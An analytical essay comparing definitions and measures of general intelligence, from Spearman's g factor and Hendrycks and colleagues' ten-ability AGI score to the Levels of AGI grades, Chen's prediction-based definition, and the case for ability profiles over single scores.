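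The best argument that efficient problem-solving amounts to general intelligence is that anything else intelligence might require should show in the results. Suppose two systems solve all the same problems with the same resources, including kinds of problem that nobody prepared them for, but only one has anything like human working memory. If intelligence required working memory, the system without it should fail at some problems or need more resources to solve them. Since it does neither, it is hard to say what it lacks. The claim also applies equally to people, animals and machines, since an observer can compare how well an octopus, a child and a robot open a jar without knowing how any of them thinks.

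The difficulty is the word "enough", because the claim sets no standard for range or efficiency. Its main rivals take their standards from people.

### The g factor

Some psychologists identify general intelligence with *g*, the common factor in mental test scores, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. In simplified form, researchers extract it in four steps:

1. Give several different tests to a large group of people.
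2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlations are almost always positive.
3. Look for one factor that could account for these correlations. Each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor, and multiplying the loadings of two tests should give the correlation between them.
4. Estimate each person's g from their scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings.

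Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number series and 0.48 with mental rotation, and number series correlates 0.42 with mental rotation. Loadings on g of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for mental rotation fit exactly, because each correlation equals the product of the two tests' loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for example). Squaring the loadings shows that g accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary, 49% in number series and 36% in mental rotation. The rest comes from more specific abilities and measurement error.

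Real studies use many more tests and usually find clusters of tests that correlate with one another more strongly than g alone would predict. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises John Carroll's model, which has g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

A common factor in test scores need not correspond to a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations could arise if each test drew on many small, independent processes and different tests shared some of them.

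A g factor doesn't have to exist among machines either, because g describes how the members of a group differ. In a group of calculators that can't translate and translation programs that can't add, the two skills are negatively correlated, so there is no general factor. And if there were a thousand identical machines that could solve any problem, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlations from which to extract g. Each machine would surely still have general intelligence, so general intelligence can't require a g factor.

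Language models resemble people more closely in this respect. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. A common factor in their scores may therefore mainly reflect that amount. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without referring to the research on people.

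### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's levels with Cattell's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. They leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and give 10 points to each of ten broad abilities, so a score of 100 means AGI.

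| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and understanding other minds, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. Testers mark the answers by hand, using sample questions and any suitable datasets, so two testers may give different scores.

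To test memory storage, a tester might ask a model to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. Retrieval tests include listing uses for a pencil and noticing that a question about Napoleon's South African campaign has a false premise. Both models could produce ideas quickly, but they often made things up.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes GPT-5's higher score mainly to images, audio, a much larger context window and better mathematics. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, so there is no official score for a 2026 system.

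*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that fixing the list of abilities in advance prevents a developer from passing by choosing only the ones its system is good at. But it adds that breadth here means covering ten areas, not coping with unfamiliar conditions.

It is also unclear whether a list based on human test scores suits machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for visual reasoning, abilities that tend to go together in people. A blind person would lose most of the points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory, although blindness doesn't make anyone less intelligent.

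The sharpest disagreement with the problem-solving claim is about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a huge context window to make up for having no long-term memory, or a search tool to make up for poor recall. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. Under the problem-solving claim, a workaround is another way to solve the problem, and any waste counts against the system's efficiency. This view seems fairer, since people use notebooks too. If a context window can't hold weeks of work, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, the system will fail a test with long enough tasks.

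### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the grades for general systems: a "Competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of 2024 had reached only the lowest grade, "Emerging AGI".

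This framework is closer than its rivals to the problem-solving claim because it grades what a system can do, regardless of how. Learning new skills is one of the tasks expected of a general system. But the resources a system uses don't affect its grade, so one that uses a huge amount of energy for every answer can get the same grade as one that runs on a phone.

The word "most" is also a problem. If it means more than half, a system that beats 99% of skilled adults at 51% of tasks and fails at all the others is a general "Virtuoso", while one that matches the 80th percentile at everything is only "Competent".

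*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the framework recognises only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five, based on the number and variety of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. Finer grades help, but someone still has to decide how to count tasks, such as whether translating into French and into Spanish is one task or two.

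### Chen's comparison

Chen judges six definitions by Carnap's criteria. His main verdicts are:

| Intelligence as | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Useful in research on people | May not predict what a machine can do elsewhere |
| Solving complex problems | Simple and close to AI practice | "Complex" is inexact |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Hard to compare rewards between people and machines |
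| Adapting to environments | Widely supported by researchers | Could include bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Draws attention to how systems learn | Would rank children above adults |
| Predicting accurately | Easy to test | Leaves out acting on the prediction |

Chen prefers an extended version of the last one, in which intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. In his example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent because she benefits more.

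Requiring the benefit to come from a prediction is a good way to exclude luck. It also suggests a practical test. Chen would ask a laundry robot when to hang clothes outside and when to bring them in, then measure how wet the clothes are at the end.

His case against the alternatives is weaker. He objects to external rewards partly because people value the same reward differently, but accepts the same subjectivity when he defines benefit. He also says maximising reward favours a greedy child who eats one marshmallow now over a patient child who waits for two. This is true only if the reward at each moment is judged separately. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards over time, so the patient child scores higher.

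His objection to "complex" doesn't apply to efficient problem-solving, because difficulty can be measured by comparing a solver with blind search or with other solvers. He also imagines a man who, inside a superhuman robot, solves more problems than he could alone but is no more intelligent. Counting the robot as a resource mostly answers this objection.

Chen's definition doesn't account for the range of problems solved or the resources used. He criticises Deep Blue because it can only play chess, but a chess program meets his definition, since it predicts its opponent's replies and benefits by winning. He also accepts that "more intelligent" can mean either predicting better or benefiting more, but gives no rule for comparing someone who does one better with someone who does the other better. Carnap, by contrast, defined two concepts when he found two meanings of "probability".

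Chen concludes that the AI systems now in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, because they only react to inputs and don't pursue any benefit. That description fits an image classifier better than an agent that explores an ARC-AGI-3 game, records how the controls work and plans its moves.

### Four difficult cases

**An efficient specialist.** Suppose a program plays perfect chess on as little power as a wristwatch uses, but can do nothing else. Most people would say it doesn't have general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* calls such a system narrow, and it would score almost nothing on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. The problem-solving claim requires range, so it also excludes the program. Chen's definition and any efficiency measure based on one task would need an added requirement for range to exclude it, and somebody would then have to choose the other tasks and their weights.

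Suppose a mathematician spends 30 years proving a theorem that no one else could prove, while a colleague solves 300 routine problems. Many people would call the first mathematician more intelligent. Measures that ignore time, such as optimisation power, can also rank her higher. Dividing results by time puts the colleague ahead unless the theorem counts for more than 300 routine problems. Hendrycks and colleagues' score gives the first mathematician no credit for the theorem, because it measures ability only up to the level of a well-educated adult, and she may lose points for being slow.

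The problem-solving claim can accommodate her case if we compare efficiency only between people who achieve the same result. Nobody else has proved the theorem, so nobody has done it more efficiently. The drawback is that this gives only a partial ordering, in which she and her colleague can't be ranked against each other. That seems acceptable, because they are good at different things.

A language model that trains on trillions of words and then answers legal questions in seconds seems capable but slow to learn. *Levels of AGI* captures its capability and Chollet's definition captures its slow learning, but neither captures both in a single score.

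If intelligence is efficient problem-solving, how intelligent a model is depends on whether the resources used to train it count. If they do, and they are spread over all the questions the model answers, the model becomes more intelligent with each question, although nothing about it has changed. If training is left out, a developer can make a model more efficient by training it more. Testing the model on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and counting only the resources it uses from the start of the test, avoids both results, as long as the tester knows what the training covered.

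A system could solve every problem it is given but never find one itself. For example, a laboratory assistant might answer every question correctly but never mention a strange residue in a flask unless someone asked about it. This seems to be a gap in its intelligence. Chen's definition comes closest to treating it as one, because it includes unprompted predictions such as forming a hypothesis. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

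The problem-solving claim can include problem-finding if the goals are broad enough. An assistant whose goal is to make discoveries has to find problems, while one whose goal is to answer questions does not. Broader goals make success harder to score, since a tester has to judge which discoveries were worth making. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) introduces a test of how well language models generate scientific ideas. The test is relevant evidence, but it still gives the model a problem that somebody else has set, because it asks for the ideas.

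The assistant may also be able to notice the residue but have no tendency to mention it. A tester could check by asking whether anything in the room looks unusual. If the assistant then points to the flask, it lacks initiative more than intelligence.

The claim can therefore cover all four cases only if its range includes unfamiliar problems and goals that leave room for discovery. Those conditions cover much of what rival definitions cover by listing learning, memory or creativity separately.

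### A single score or a profile

Even if efficient problem-solving is all that general intelligence requires, one number may not be able to measure it. GPT-5's total of 57 comes from weighting all ten abilities equally. The total would be 100 if only mathematics counted and 0 if only memory storage did.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is much more secure, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability and no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Few comparisons are this simple. A model that matched GPT-5 except for scoring 8 in memory storage and 3 in mathematics would lead by 58% to 57% with equal weights, but doubling the weight of mathematics would put GPT-5 ahead by 61% to 55%.

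*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but gives half of the total score to sensory and motor ability, much of which they exclude. Under its formula, a language model with full marks for thinking and none for sensing and moving scores 50%, while a robot with half marks for thinking and full marks for sensing and moving scores 75%.

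Judgments of efficiency depend just as much on which resource is measured. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put GPT-5.5 three points ahead of every other model on its index, which averages several benchmarks. GPT-5.5 produced about 40% less text than its predecessor on these tests but cost about 20% more to run, so whether it was more efficient depends on whether one counts text or money. It also had the highest accuracy the company had recorded on a test of factual knowledge, but was worse than some rivals at avoiding made-up answers. Someone who needs a model that rarely makes up answers might sensibly choose one lower in the index.

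An average can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new can count as generally intelligent. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition it can't, because only a total of 100% counts as AGI, but a total of 90% makes the system look close to AGI.

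*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average for a similar reason. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 would score 0% because it has no points for memory storage. Gaining just 1 of the 10 points there would raise its overall score to 49%, which exaggerates a small improvement.

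The other option is to report each ability separately, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem-solving and social cognition. For each faculty, the profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Speed would be measured separately, partly because it depends on hardware. Shane Legg, who helped devise the single formula for universal intelligence, is a co-author.

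Problem-solving is only one of the ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues use the term for solving problems within particular domains, so their list does not refute the claim that problem-solving in a broader sense is sufficient for general intelligence. They include the other faculties because they expect a system that is weak in any of them to fail at some real tasks. Their list is therefore a hypothesis about what a broad problem-solver needs. Testing it will be difficult, because they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

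The abilities of AI systems in 2026 are uneven enough that they need a profile of separate scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averages 42% across ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which obscures its success on the first test and its failure on the second. Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI improves fastest where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful. If they are right, an average of popular tests will tend to overstate a system's general ability, because developers can most easily improve the abilities that are easiest to test.

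Models with the same profile can still differ within an ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that a model can answer one question correctly and a very similar one incorrectly, and that users can't easily predict when this will happen. Suppose two models have identical profiles and each answer 90% of tax questions correctly. One fails only on questions about foreign income, so a user can send those to an accountant. The other's mistakes follow no visible pattern, so somebody has to check every answer, and the model saves far less work.

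A profile is most useful for choosing between systems when it comes with a minimum standard for each ability the job requires. A tax office could require a low rate of invented answers and reliable memory of earlier cases, ignore musical judgement, and compare costs only among the systems that meet both standards. The office then doesn't have to decide how much musical judgement makes up for a bad memory, but a different employer would set different standards and might choose a different system.
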